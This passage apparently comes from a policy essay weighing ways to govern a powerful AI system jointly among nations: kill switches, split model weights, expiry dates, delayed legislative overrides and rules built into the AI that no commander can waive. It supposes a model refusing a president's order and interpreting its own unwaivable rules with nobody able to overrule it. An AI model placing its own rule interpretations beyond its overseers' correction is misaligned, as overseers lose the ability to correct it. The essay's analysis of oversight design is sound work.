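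This combines several of the roles. The United States has full command over ordinary decisions but needs joint authorisation for major ones. A kill switch gives each leader something like a veto, though it stops everything at once. If each of the nine leaders had a 1% chance a year of using it by mistake or in anger, the chance that at least one did would be about 9% a year. The divided weights are a stronger version of the removable bomb core, because six countries have to agree before anyone can use them. But that protection may last only until the model is running, since the machines then hold a usable copy.

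In the cyberattack, the plan would give the American president more power than the model board does. The treaty lists deploying a model as a major decision, but not giving individual instructions to a model already in use. If the blackout counted as an ordinary decision, the American majority could order it. The other founders could respond only by switching off the data centres, including those defending their own hospitals. But the plan also calls for limits in the AI's specification to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person, and a model with those limits might refuse the order.

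This arrangement is still much better than a board of seven Americans for a country worried about American domination, because the other founders would have switches on their own territory.

### Additions that could suit any role

An expiry date would force a new decision about who should control the system. MacAskill's arrangement would last until five years after the development of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. He expects people to design a better permanent arrangement once they have had longer to think about it and have advanced AI to help them. But by then the United States may no longer need the other countries, and it could demand a larger share of control in return for renewing the agreement. Like an expiring charter for the model board, the agreement would also have to specify who controls the system if the talks fail.

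A delayed legislative override would let the legislature replace a decision by the board or the president, but only after two votes some weeks apart. For example, Congress could cancel a surveillance programme by voting against it in March and May. The delay would protect the board from a panicked or short-lived majority, and would give an election or public debate time to affect the outcome. The override would not help with the blackout, which would be over before the first vote. The law could freeze irreversible actions as soon as the first vote passed, but that vote would then work as an immediate veto. A narrow majority that never expected to win the second vote could extend the freeze by repeatedly calling new first votes.

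Some rules could be built into the system so that no commander could waive them. The system might refuse to interfere in an election, to conceal its instructions from the legislature, or to help anyone take command unlawfully. Such rules would bind the president and the board equally, and would still work if both agreed to break the law. They would also narrow the assumption that the system obeys its lawful commander, because it would sometimes refuse.

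People have to write unwaivable rules before they know which cases will arise. Suppose foreign hackers were changing vote totals on election night. Repairing the totals might save the election, or it might itself break a rule against election interference. The system would have to interpret the rule, and nobody could overrule its interpretation. MacAskill's plan lets two-thirds of the votes amend the rules, so people could correct a bad rule, but any group with that share of the votes could also remove a good one.
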